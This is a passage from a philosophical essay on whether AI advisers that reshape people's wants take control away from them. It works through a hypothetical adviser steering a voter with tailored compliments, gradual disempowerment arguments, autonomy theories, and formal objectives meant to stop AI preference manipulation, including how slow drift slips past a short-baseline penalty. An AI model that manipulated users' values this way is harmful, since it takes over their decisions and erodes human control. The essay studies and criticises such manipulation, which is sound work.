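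People tailored their influence to individuals long before AI. A mother knows her son better than a chatbot knows most of its users, and a good canvasser adjusts to whoever opens the door. AI has mainly made tailoring practical at scale, where anyone who wanted to influence millions of people used to have to send them much the same message. But in experiments, tailoring has so far added little to AI's persuasiveness, so for now this is a small difference of degree.

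Constant feedback may matter more. Schumpeter thought people reasoned better at bridge than about politics because the game has clear rules and every mistake shows at once. A developer who can retrain an AI adviser on millions of reactions is in a similar position to the bridge player, while the adviser's users may wait years to learn whether they voted for the right plan. Parents and shopkeepers also adjust to people's reactions, but they deal with only a few people at a time. Politicians and broadcasters reach many people but have to wait for polls and ratings. AI combines quick feedback with a large audience. This is again a difference of degree, though it gives the adviser a growing advantage over the people it advises.

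### Twenty-five sources or one

The number of people who consult the same system matters because separate influences tend to cancel out. Suppose 25 independent sources, such as a newspaper, a vicar and a talkative barber, each move the town's vote by 0.4 percentage points, and each is equally likely to favour A or B. If 15 favour B and 10 favour A, the net effect is that of five sources, or 2 points. This is a typical result. For $n$ independent sources that each move the vote by $s$ points, the standard deviation of the total, which measures its typical size, is

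$$s\sqrt{n} = 0.4 \times \sqrt{25} = 2.$$

If 25 copies of one system replace these sources, they all push the same way, and the vote moves by $25 \times 0.4 = 10$ points, even though each copy is no more persuasive than the source it replaced. Twenty-five independent sources would all push the same way by chance in only about one in 17 million towns. If A starts with 600 votes and B with 400, a 2-point shift to B would leave A ahead 580 to 420, while a 10-point shift would produce a tie.

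Most real sources lie somewhere between these extremes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two sources, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that they always agree, the typical shift is

$$s\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}.$$

| Correlation between sources | Typical shift in the vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points |
| 0.1 | 3.7 points |
| 0.5 | 7.2 points |
| 1 | 10.0 points |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the shift. Human sources are correlated too, since the vicar and the barber may read the same newspaper. A country with a single state broadcaster could come close to the bottom row. The difference between AI and human sources is therefore also one of degree, but it can turn influence into the dominating control that Ingham describes. Whoever sets the leaning of a single system doesn't need the coordination that twenty-five independent people would need to decide the vote.

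How much AI systems will shift a vote depends on more than how many there are. Products from several companies may lean the same way if the companies train them on similar text. Unlike political parties, which win votes by opposing each other, AI companies can win customers without their products disagreeing about planning policy. A single system can also push people in different directions. A flattering chatbot that told both A's supporters and B's supporters they were right might make both groups more stubborn while hardly changing the total.

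### Makers who also deliver the outcome

The company behind the town's adviser might also sell the software that designs the plan and manages its construction. It would then help shape a want and profit from satisfying it. This also has precedents. Cigarette makers sell what they advertise, and the Danish prime minister's party influenced its supporters' views on cuts while leading the government.

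People can usually protect themselves by judging the result, as smokers can with a bad cigarette. They lose some of that protection if they also rely on the adviser to tell them how well plan B has worked. Residents will know whether they are stuck in traffic, but not whether plan A would have been cheaper. This, too, is a difference of degree, and it depends on how much people can find out without the adviser.

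Achieving an outcome has also always required help from many people. Builders, clerks and printers could refuse to take part, and even an unpopular government had to keep enough of them willing to work. AI could make much of that help unnecessary.

### When culture no longer depends on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025), whose conference version is titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, centers on this loss of dependence. It argues that people influence the economy, culture and the state by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human participation to function and so tend to serve people. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. The losses can reinforce each other, because economic power shapes the stories a culture tells, and changes in culture affect how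 people vote and spend. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, without any sudden takeover.

This argument bears on wants most directly through culture. Until recently, people made nearly all the songs, sermons and news that shaped other people, and they had to stay alive to pass them on. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical response, accepts that this has limited cultural evolution to ways of life in which humans remain economically productive. If AI makes human labour obsolete, that constraint will disappear.

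*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, argues that cultural evolution running on AI is an existential risk. Its title refers to a prophecy that led many Xhosa people in southern Africa to kill their cattle in the 1850s, which contributed to a severe famine. Beliefs usually spread less easily when they harm the people who hold them. But if AI systems wrote most of what people read, and learned much of it from each other, such beliefs might keep spreading despite the harm.

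Parents, political parties and cigarette makers all need living people to carry on what they do, but a culture that AI produced and passed on might not. That would be closer to a difference in kind. Still, needing people never guaranteed them much, because a culture can depend on human labour without serving the people who provide it, as slave societies did.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that these scenarios still rely on AI being misaligned, and says they are much less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power. Presumably an AI that served people would warn them if their culture was becoming harmful to them. How reassuring this is depends on what alignment includes. An AI could give millions of people exactly the entertainment they each asked for and still help produce a culture that few of them would have chosen.

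*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weak point in accounts of gradual disempowerment: they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped before AI could replace most human work, the economy would still need people, and some of the old constraint on culture would survive. That would not protect the town from 25 copies of the same adviser, because they can all lean towards plan B while everyone still has a job.

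## Does control require independently formed wants?

Control can't require wants formed without anyone else's influence, because nobody has such wants. It might still require a narrower kind of independence, such as independence from an AI system that is trying to bring about a particular result. Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a question about *personal autonomy*, or self-government. They disagree about whether someone can make a want her own by approving of it, even if somebody else caused her to have it.

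Nora was one of the voters who moved from plan A to plan B. She had wanted A because it would keep an old orchard, and she cared a great deal about old things. The adviser was aiming for B, and over several months it learned which stories and compliments swayed her. By the week of the vote she cared more about new homes than old trees, wanted B, and liked the person she had become. A neighbour then showed her a full log of what the adviser had done and why. She read all of it and was still pleased.

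According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but there is no consensus about why. Nora's case is milder than either, so whether it threatens her autonomy may depend on why brainwashing and addiction do.

### Approving of one's own wants

On a *structural* theory, Nora's want is her own if it fits with her other attitudes now, wherever they came from. The best-known version is Harry Frankfurt's, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which points out that people have wants about their wants. An addict may crave a drug and also want a different desire to move him to act. Frankfurt calls this second want a *second-order volition*. When the addict gives in, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it, because he has sided against the craving. Another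 addict is delighted with his addiction and would restore it if it faded. On Frankfurt's view, he takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have resisted.

Nora is like the delighted addict. She wants B and wants to be someone who wants B, so on this view the want is hers and its origin doesn't matter.

But like the neurosurgeon who implants desires, the adviser may also have given Nora her approval of the desire, and even her approval of that approval. Frankfurt thinks this series of approvals can end without an arbitrary cutoff. When someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask. This is a good answer for someone who can't stop second-guessing himself, but it helps less with Nora, because an adviser that can produce approval can presumably produce wholehearted approval.

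Frankfurt accepts that someone else may have caused a person's wants. In a footnote, he imagines that another person deliberately caused the delighted addict's addiction. Both may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for a light coming on. By the same reasoning, Nora and whoever gave the adviser its aim could both be fully responsible for her vote.

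But responsibility is different from control, and Frankfurt separates them himself. He writes that the delighted addict's "will is outside his control", although he has made it his own. To have a *free* will, a person must also be able to have a different will if he wants one. This is very close to the counterfactual account of control, applied to wants instead of outcomes, and it has the same weakness. Let $Z$ be the adviser's aim, $V$ the wants Nora would like to have, $W$ the wants she does have, and $O$ her vote. If each depends on the one before, we get

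$$Z \to V \to W \to O.$$

Nora would have voted differently if she had wanted different things, and she would have wanted different things if she had wanted to be a different sort of person. Adding a fourth or fifth level of approval makes the chain longer, but the chain still starts with the adviser's aim.

### Asking how the want arose

Gerald Dworkin developed a theory similar to Frankfurt's, but in the 1970s he added a requirement called *procedural independence*. A person must identify with her desires, and that identification must not result from influences that undermine her ability to reflect, such as deception or manipulation. To apply this requirement, we need a way to tell which influences undermine reflection and which improve it.

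John Christman proposed consulting the person instead. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he accepts that nobody is self-made, and looks for what makes some wants a person's own anyway. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out his conditions. A person P is autonomous relative to a desire D if:

1. P did not resist D's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if P had attended to it.
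2. The lack of resistance did not occur, or would not have occurred, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. The self-reflection involved is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman extended the theory from desires to values and character traits in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele. This matters for Nora because the adviser changed what she cared about as well as which plan she wanted.

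Nora didn't notice the process while it was happening. If she had realised in the first week that the adviser was choosing its compliments to win her vote for B, she would presumably have stopped using it, because she still loved the orchard then. So her want fails the test, and her approval after reading the log doesn't change that.

Christman later changed the test. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes a version from 2009. Under this version, a person is autonomous with respect to a value if she would not be *alienated* from it after sustained critical reflection, in a variety of conditions and in light of how the value arose. She would be alienated if she felt and judged that the value had no place in an acceptable story of her life. She must also be competent to reflect and to act on the value, and nothing may distort her reflection.

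Nora has more or less done this by reading the log, and she isn't alienated. She therefore fails the 1991 test but probably passes the 2009 one, unless we can show that the adviser distorted her reflection. The tests differ in whether they use Nora's judgment from when the adviser was changing her or her judgment now. The choice between earlier and later judgment also determined whether an AI should convert Bob to conspiracy theories.

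Prunkl applies the 2009 test to AI. She argues that to tell whether a system is manipulative, we need to find out whether users endorse their decisions when they have a chance to reflect, not just observe their behaviour. The test would probably have identified many of the cases in which people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, but it would not identify what the adviser did to Nora.

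Quante argues that the later test is too weak. On the most charitable reading, it excludes only people so deeply alienated that they can't present a "minimally settled sense" of themselves to others. But a stricter version might demand more than ordinary people can manage. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers the related worry that requiring self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

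Quante prefers a structure of *default and challenge*, in which we treat people as autonomous unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. This would suit elections, since no official could examine how every voter reached their choice. A log showing that one system had steered hundreds of voters towards its own aim would be a good reason to challenge the default.

Alfred Mele's own theory starts from a pair of psychological twins. One became devoted to her work through years of effort and reflection, while brainwashers gave the other the same values overnight. A structural theory has to treat the twins alike, because their present attitudes match, but most people think only the first governs herself. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* places Mele among the philosophers who explain this by *bypassing*, meaning that the brainwashers went around the second twin's capacities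 to assess, endorse and sustain her own values. It is less clear whether the adviser bypassed Nora's capacities. It talked to her, so she had some opportunity to assess what it told her, but the compliments may have worked without her assessing them.

### Too much history, or none

Historical theories lead to a regress. The old Nora would have objected to the adviser's methods because she had standards about how people should persuade one another. She got those standards from her parents and a strict history teacher, and never agreed to their methods either. If a want is hers only when its history meets her own standards, those standards need an acceptable history too, judged by still earlier standards. Eventually we get back to a small child who has no standards. The philosopher Galen Strawson used a similar regress to argue that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do.

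The regress is a smaller problem for a theory of control. To find out whether the adviser controls the vote, we only need standards that the adviser didn't produce. Nora learned hers from her history teacher, so they can be independent of the adviser without being independent of every influence. This solution fails only for people who learned their earliest standards from the same system, or from another system with the same aim.

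A person with no past raises the opposite difficulty. In one thought experiment, a freak accident creates a healthy adult who already has values and can reason about them. If autonomy requires having formed one's values by earlier reflection, this *instant agent* isn't autonomous on her first morning, even if her mind is exactly like that of someone who is. Mele's approach can avoid this result by requiring only the absence of a bad history. Nobody bypassed the instant agent's capacities, since she had none before the accident.

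But suppose a company could create 1,000 such adults, all of whom prefer plan B, and give them the vote. The company would control the result without bypassing anyone's capacities. So even if these voters are all autonomous by a reasonable standard, someone else can control what they decide together. A theory of autonomy can't settle who has control unless it also accounts for who could have made people want something else.

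### Being able to change one's mind

By 1988 Dworkin thought autonomy depended on whether people can ask if they should identify with their desires, and try to change those desires if the answer is no. He had earlier thought it depended on whether people do identify with them. On his later view, Nora can be autonomous wherever her want came from, as long as she can still revise it.

To apply this, we need to know how Nora would respond to a good reason to reconsider. Suppose a surveyor finds that plan B would put the new homes on unstable ground. Nora might think this over and perhaps go back to A. But if the adviser has taught her that everyone who criticises B is a snob or a liar, she may dismiss the surveyor without listening. We could distinguish these cases by telling her about the ground and seeing how she responds, but not by asking whether she approves of her want, because she could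 be equally pleased with it in both.

Whether people can still revise their views is easier to test than how they formed them. Persuasion fades after a single chat, which suggests that one conversation seldom makes a view permanent, but most of the Claude users who acted on conspiracy theories did not revise those beliefs.

*Human autonomy with AI in the loop* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of autonomy as self-control, and finds that recommender systems can strengthen or weaken it. By filtering information, a recommender can help people make their own decisions. It can also act as a "remote control" that narrows the ways they can respond.

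Someone may have great power to revise their wants and still have nothing of their own to guide the revision. In Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", the narrator, Mark, receives a psychological profile combined from those of 4,000 dead people, along with technology for adjusting it. He chooses to fall in love with a woman called Julia, and does. He has more say over his desires than almost anyone, but he is troubled because he has to choose using preferences that came from strangers.

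An adviser could also reverse each change of mind. If Nora reads the surveyor's report on Tuesday and returns to plan A, the adviser may have persuaded her to support plan B again by Friday. She can change her mind as often as she likes and still end up voting for B. To have control, she needs some chance to reconsider without the adviser's involvement, which for most people means talking to somebody else.

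### Learning independence from other people

*Relational* theorists of autonomy think people need the influence of others to be autonomous. A child learns to ask whether she should want something partly because the people around her ask her and take her answers seriously. *The social dimension of autonomy* discusses Axel Honneth's view that people need recognition from others to develop the capacities autonomy requires. On this view, a want Nora formed alone in a cabin would not be the ideal. An AI that listened to her and argued fairly could make her more autonomous, as a good teacher might.

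*The social dimension of autonomy* objects that Honneth's theory can't account for people who are dominated but don't experience it as domination, and concludes that a person's actual social standing matters as well as whether they feel recognised. Nora may feel more respected than ever, because the adviser constantly complimented her. Marina Oshana, another relational theorist, argues that a contented slave lacks autonomy whatever he thinks of his life, because other people have the power to decide how he lives. Applying her view to Nora means asking how much power the adviser has over her, regardless of how she feels about it, much as Pettit did with the kind governor.

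Some relational theorists go further and deny that people can be autonomous in acting on certain wants, such as those based on a demeaning view of themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories that exclude wants in this way *substantive*, and distinguishes them from *content-neutral* theories such as Frankfurt's. With a substantive theory, one could condemn some engineered wants without investigating their history. But somebody would have to say what is good for people, as with Lukes's idea of real interests.

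Andrea Westlund's relational theory is more neutral. She argues that autonomy requires being ready to answer for one's commitments when others challenge them. Nora's neighbour could ask why new homes are worth losing the orchard. If Nora takes the question seriously and answers with her own reasons, that is better evidence of autonomy than her being pleased. It isn't conclusive, since the adviser may have supplied the reasons and rehearsed them with her.

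### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

Derk Pereboom's *four-case argument* challenges the idea that manipulation differs from ordinary causes in a way that matters for responsibility. In each case Professor Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. He approves of the desire he acts on and can respond to reasons, so he meets the usual conditions set by *compatibilists*, who think people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Only the causes of his selfishness differ:

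- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning selfish just before he decides.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
- **Case 3:** His community trained him to reason this way as a child.
- **Case 4:** Ordinary causes determined his character and his decision, and nobody manipulated him.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He sees no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either.

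Compatibilists have two main replies. *Hard-liners* agree that the cases are alike but deny that manipulation rules out responsibility, even in Case 1. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes *soft-liners* as holding Plum responsible in some manipulation cases but not others. Fischer, a soft-liner, thinks Plum is not responsible in Case 1, because the process that produces the decision isn't his own, but can be responsible in Case 2, where the neuroscientists only designed him at the start.

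Whether other people control what Plum does depends on whether they could have chosen a different result, not on whether he deserves blame. In Cases 1 and 2, the neuroscientists could have made him generous. His community could perhaps have done so in Case 3, though less reliably. In Case 4, nobody was choosing how he turned out. Someone could therefore agree with Pereboom that Plum is equally responsible, or equally blameless, in all four cases, and still think that other people control what he does in only some of them. Fischer's distinction between Cases 1 and 2 need not mark a difference in control, because skilled programmers at Plum's birth could have as much control as someone with a button.

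Pereboom denies that the manipulators' intentions matter to responsibility, since a machine that came about by accident could have the same effect on Plum. The closest case in the town is an adviser whose training accidentally made it lean towards B. Nobody chose that result, so nobody took control from the voters, but they may still have lost it, as judges can when courts receive large amounts of fake evidence.

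### Setting a goal and ratifying one

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. A *goal* is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. People can therefore lose control even if they achieve every goal they have. They may be unable to set goals at all, like a patient in a coma, or able to set only hopeless or self-defeating ones. They may also be unable to change a goal when they need to. For example, a tourist who refuses to leave his planned route after the road closes will miss his flight and his holiday.

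It is unclear whether Nora sets the goal of getting plan B. Chin and colleagues don't require people to have created their own goals. They accept that people may not have consciously chosen the values behind their goals, and describe an individual's goals as "ultimately ratified within a single locus of agency", however much society has shaped those goals. Nora has ratified the goal of getting B, so on this view, which is essentially Frankfurt's, it seems to count as hers.

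But Chin and colleagues also treat radicalisation as a loss of control. They arrange goals in a hierarchy, from everyday tasks up to ideals, and hold that people lose control when their lower goals stop serving their higher ones. One of their examples is Jaswant Singh Chail. In 2021, when he was 19, he went to the Queen's residence with a crossbow, intending to kill her, after an AI companion called Sarai encouraged him. Chin and colleagues warn that this kind of drift can feel to the person like a change in their authentic preferences.

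Suppose Nora still wants a safe town for her grandchildren more than anything else, and plan B would make the town less safe. She has then lost some control, even though she approves of B. But if the adviser changed her highest goals as well, her goals may no longer conflict. Looking for conflicts between goals therefore detects engineered wants only when the engineering is careless. Chin and colleagues also can't object that Nora's new goals are worse than her old ones, because their account of control doesn't depend on how good a person's goals are.

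Their requirement that people be able to reset their goals is more useful. A parliament that ratifies a treaty it didn't write has some control over whether the treaty takes effect, because it can refuse. It has none if whoever wrote the treaty can keep replacing members until the parliament ratifies it. Similarly, Nora's approval helps set the goal only if she could have withheld it. If the adviser would have kept trying until she gave in, and was sure to succeed, her approval made no difference.

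The town can keep control of the decision even if the adviser takes away Nora's control of her own vote, as long as the adviser can't do this to enough other voters to change the majority.

Chin and colleagues accept that an AI system can itself be in control if it sets goals and has the means to achieve them. They also note that a shepherd with a dog can control a flock without directing each sheep. An adviser that aims for plan B could therefore count as being in control, with the voters and the council as its means, but so could the town, with the council as its means. While both want B, we can't tell which of them is setting the goal, but we could if one of them changed its mind. If the town would follow the adviser to plan A, but the adviser would talk the town back to plan B if the town changed its mind, then the adviser is setting the goal.

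## Can independence be measured against a world without the AI?

On the simplest definition, a want is independent of an AI system if the person would have had it without the AI's action. Nora would still have wanted plan A if the adviser had been switched off during those months, so her want for plan B is not independent of the adviser.

The comparison world, or *baseline*, lacks only the AI, so it still contains parents, teachers and political parties. Applying the definition doesn't require deciding whether the new wants are better than the old ones.

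But the definition gives strange results when something else would have had the same effect. Suppose a newspaper campaign would have won Nora over to plan B in the same week. Her want then counts as independent because she would have wanted B without the adviser, even though the adviser's compliments produced it. Like Turner's test for manipulation, the definition also gives false alarms. A want that changes because of the adviser's flood warning counts as not independent if nobody else would have given the warning.

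### Three rules for an AI

Carroll and colleagues turned this baseline into objectives that an AI could follow. In their model of changing rewards, $\theta_t$ is a person's state of mind at step $t$, and $R_\theta$ is the reward function that goes with it. Let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the plan of doing nothing at every step. The person's *natural reward evolution* is the probability of each path their states of mind might take under that plan:

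$$P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. An AI influences someone if its own plan $\pi$ makes any of these paths more or less likely, whether or not anybody meant it to.

One rule is to **judge outcomes by the wants people would have had**. The AI chooses the plan that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

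where $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ is the AI's action. At each step, the AI averages the scores of all the people you might have become by then without it, weighted by how likely each one was. Unlike a rule that fixes your initial wants for ever, this allows you to change your mind. But if you were going to change for the worse, the AI has to accept the worse version of you as its judge. It may also still change you, for reasons that come up below.

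A stricter rule is to **forbid any change from the natural path**. The AI maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

The AI tries to satisfy your current preferences at each step, but only with plans that let your mind develop exactly as it would have without the AI. This stops it from converting Bob to conspiracy theories, but also from warning the town about the flood.

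Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is to **act only where every reachable version of the person gains**. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total score you would expect from plan $\pi$ if state of mind $\theta$ judged every step. The AI may use a plan only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

The AI picks a passing plan that it can't improve for any version of you without making it worse for another. This allows some influence, but lets every person you could become veto a plan. These vetoes often rule out doing anything.

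### The reluctant poet

Derek, the reluctant poet in the example adapted from Parfit, would never try a poet's life unless an AI persuaded him. Without the AI, he would go on dreaming of that life, so he would still want to be a poet at every step. Suppose the dreaming Derek scores each step as a poet at 10 and each step of his ordinary life at 0. If the AI judges outcomes by the wants he would have had without it, ten steps of poetry score 100 and leaving him alone scores 0. The AI therefore persuades him to write, and he ends up hating the life, as before.

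So an AI whose objective is based entirely on what Derek would have wanted without it still gives him wants he would not otherwise have had. The baseline determines whose wants are used to judge the outcome, but it doesn't limit what happens to Derek's mind before then.

Under both stricter rules, the best plan spares Derek by leaving him alone. The table gives the best plan under each rule in five of Carroll and colleagues' examples.

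| Example | Judge by the wants people would have had | Forbid any change from the natural path | Act only if every version gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the conspiracy theories | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Derek the poet | Persuade him | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| News or clickbait | Show clickbait | Show news (the default) | Show news (the default) |
| Diana and the personal trainer | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
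| Charlie's drinking water | Frighten him | Do nothing | Frighten him |

The strict rules often lead to inaction because an adviser that answers a question nearly always changes a belief, and even that takes the person off their natural path. Under the veto rule, one objecting version of the town is enough to block an action. Because a state of mind includes beliefs, residents who don't know about the flood risk count as a version of the town. They would see losing plan A only as a loss, and their veto would prevent the AI from giving them the warning that would change their minds.

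Charlie's case shows that the veto can also permit too much. He always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for. At first he aims for two and drinks one, which he scores at −1. The AI can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. The original Charlie would score drinking two units at 0, so he approves. The frightened Charlie also prefers drinking two units to drinking one, but he is so anxious that he scores his new life at −5. His anxiety doesn't affect his approval, because he compares the two plans while frightened and it lowers both scores equally. The veto therefore lets the AI make Charlie worse off by his own scores, because no version of him compares his life before the fright with his life after it.

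The veto rule does allow some influence that most people would welcome. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may persuade Taylor to take up either career, but the rule doesn't determine which. If the AI chooses, Taylor will be glad of the help and will want the career that the AI picked. This may be an acceptable way to end the indecision, but it is still a small case of self-ratifying control.

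### A penalty for moving people's values

To discourage an AI from altering people's values, Harms multiplied the power that its plan adds, compared with doing nothing, by a measure of similarity:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \text{added power} \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big).$$

Here $V$ is the person's values and $\pi_0$ is the plan of doing nothing. The similarity is 1 if the AI leaves the probabilities of different values unchanged, and it falls towards 0 the more the AI changes them. One version Harms suggested is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

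If there is a 95% chance that Nora will want A when the AI does nothing, and a 5% chance after months of persuasion, the similarity is about 0.07. The persuasion would reduce the AI's score by 93%.

Harms admitted that this measure was crude. It discourages an AI from helping people develop in ways they would welcome on reflection, even through conversations about the history of philosophy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, took up this objection and added that the AI could not defend people against other manipulators. Suppose a rival company's chatbot is about to change Nora's values. If her own AI did nothing, the rival would succeed, so the penalty compares her with the Nora the rival would have changed. Protecting her therefore lowers the AI's score, probably even if she asked for protection.

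Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse than Dai had said, because the AI could not even let people use general-purpose tools to protect themselves. In the extreme, it might manipulate people itself, on behalf of whoever would have manipulated them without it.

Dai also asked what the world would be like if the AI did nothing. Its owners would presumably switch it off as useless and build another. Harms had worried about this too. If the replacement would have brainwashed people, the penalty gives the original AI a reason to brainwash them in the same way.

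### A baseline that lasts a minute

Harms's answer was to make the baseline very short by supposing that the AI has a tiny chance each minute, such as one in $10^{30}$, of freezing for that minute. The baseline is what the person would value if the AI froze now, after everything it has already done. Nobody would replace an AI because it paused for a minute, and a rival could do little in that time. The AI could build someone a fortress against manipulators if they asked for one, because their values at any minute would be almost the same with or without that minute's work.

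This answers Dai's objections fairly well, but it misses slow drift. Suppose the adviser lowers the chance that Nora wants A by one percentage point a day, from 95% to 5% over 90 days. Even if the baseline lasts a whole day, each comparison shows a change of only one percentage point.

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Nora after one day's influence, and Nora if the adviser had paused that day | At least 0.999 |
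| All 90 daily similarities multiplied together | 0.97 |
| Nora after 90 days of influence, and Nora after 90 days without it | 0.07 |

The adviser can reduce the total penalty further by changing Nora more slowly. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so a step half as big incurs a quarter of the penalty. The adviser needs twice as many steps, so the total penalty is halved. With a baseline of one minute, it could change Nora completely with almost no penalty.

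Harms's power formula doesn't directly reward an AI for changing what people value, so the drift would have to be a side effect or a means of increasing people's power. But the short baseline would do very little to prevent it. Harms also considered spreading the penalty over past and future versions of the person. This would penalize more of the drift, but the longer the period covered, the more Dai's objections would apply again.

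One commenter suggested that each request could permit the AI an ordinary amount of influence, such as a teacher would have over someone who asked to learn philosophy. Harms thought this was promising, but he worried that the AI might use this influence for something other than teaching. For example, a propagandist might offer it resources in return for changing the person's values.

### Removing the reward for changing wants

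Developers could remove an AI's reward for influence instead of adding a penalty for it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to harm on purpose and its proper state is hard to specify. Their main example is people's preferences.

A *path-specific objective* counts the clicks that a recommender earns by suggesting things a user already likes, but not the extra clicks it earns by changing what the user likes. Let $a$ be the action the AI is considering, $\bar{a}$ a default action, and $Z_a$ the person's wants as they would develop after $a$. An ordinary AI chooses the action that maximises its total reward $U(a, Z_a)$. An AI with a path-specific objective maximises

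$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}}),$$

which is the reward it would get if it took action $a$ but the person's wants developed as they would have after the default.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A robot with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot will take the short way. Similarly, an adviser trained like this would gain nothing by making voters easier to please, but it could still help them if they changed their minds for other reasons.

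The default can come from simulating a trusted plan, from a rule about how wants usually change, or from the wants people have now. Carroll and colleagues group this approach with the rule that judges outcomes by the wants people would have had, so it is unlikely to protect Derek. The AI's reward for making him a poet comes from the poetry and does not depend on his later change of heart.

An AI with no incentive to change what people want may still do so by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet. They think people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live with influences from many directions.

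The paper's own simulation was not stable, because its users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly.

The baseline is also hard to observe. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effect that a path-specific objective needs, because researchers would have to watch someone receive the AI's recommendations while their wants developed as if they had received the default ones. Developers can calculate the effect in a simulation, but for real people they need further assumptions.

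### What counts as "without the AI"?

Researchers who study real platforms have to choose a baseline to represent the world without the AI. Carroll and colleagues report that the most common choice is a feed in reverse chronological order. Others have used a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. The choice can change the result, and none of these baselines is neutral. A chronological feed, for instance, favours people who post often.

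*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* starts from a more ambitious ideal, the "natural" changes in preferences that people would undergo if they could see and take in all the available content and had full say over how their preferences developed. Nobody is in that position, so the researchers used random recommendations as a stand-in. In their simulation, random recommendations also shifted preferences, but towards the opposite end of the range from the trained recommenders. When the researchers penalised the recommender for moving people away from both this path and their initial preferences, its score as judged by the "natural" preferences rose from −1.09 to 4.57. The researchers accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete, so the penalty will also discourage some harmless ones.

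The choice gets harder as more people use AI. The 25 copies of one system together moved the town's vote by 10 percentage points. If we remove only one copy, the vote still moves by 9.6 points, so each copy seems almost harmless when tested alone, even though together they could decide the result. The test therefore has to remove all the systems that lean the same way, including any that would replace them.

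Removing all AI would avoid this problem, but it would also change people's jobs, medical care and the news they read. The result would be a guess about a world nobody has lived in. For someone who has used AI since childhood, there may be no sufficiently definite fact about what they would want in that world.

### Control groups as a measured baseline

Researchers could keep some people off an AI system and measure what they come to want, rather than imagine a world without it. The feed experiments and the two-week break from ChatGPT did this on a small scale. To provide a baseline for wants, a control group would have to stay off the system for years. Its members would also have to be people who had never used the system, because a system's influence can outlast its use, as the experiment on X suggested.

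Suppose 55% of the adviser's users want plan B, compared with 40% of a randomly chosen control group. Then among 1,000 users, at least 150 of the 550 who want B would not have wanted it without the adviser. This comparison measures the adviser's effect on the vote, which is what matters for the town's control, but it can't show whether any one person, such as Nora, wants B independently of the adviser.

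People in the control group would also talk to people who used the adviser. If a third of its effect reached them this way, 45% of them would want B, and the measured effect would fall from 15 points to 10. Researchers could reduce this problem by keeping whole towns or regions off the system. But those places would still receive news and political campaigns made with AI elsewhere, and people who wanted AI might move away. After ten years, researchers would learn what people in such a region want when they live without AI but the rest of the world uses it, which may differ from what everyone else would have wanted if AI didn't exist.

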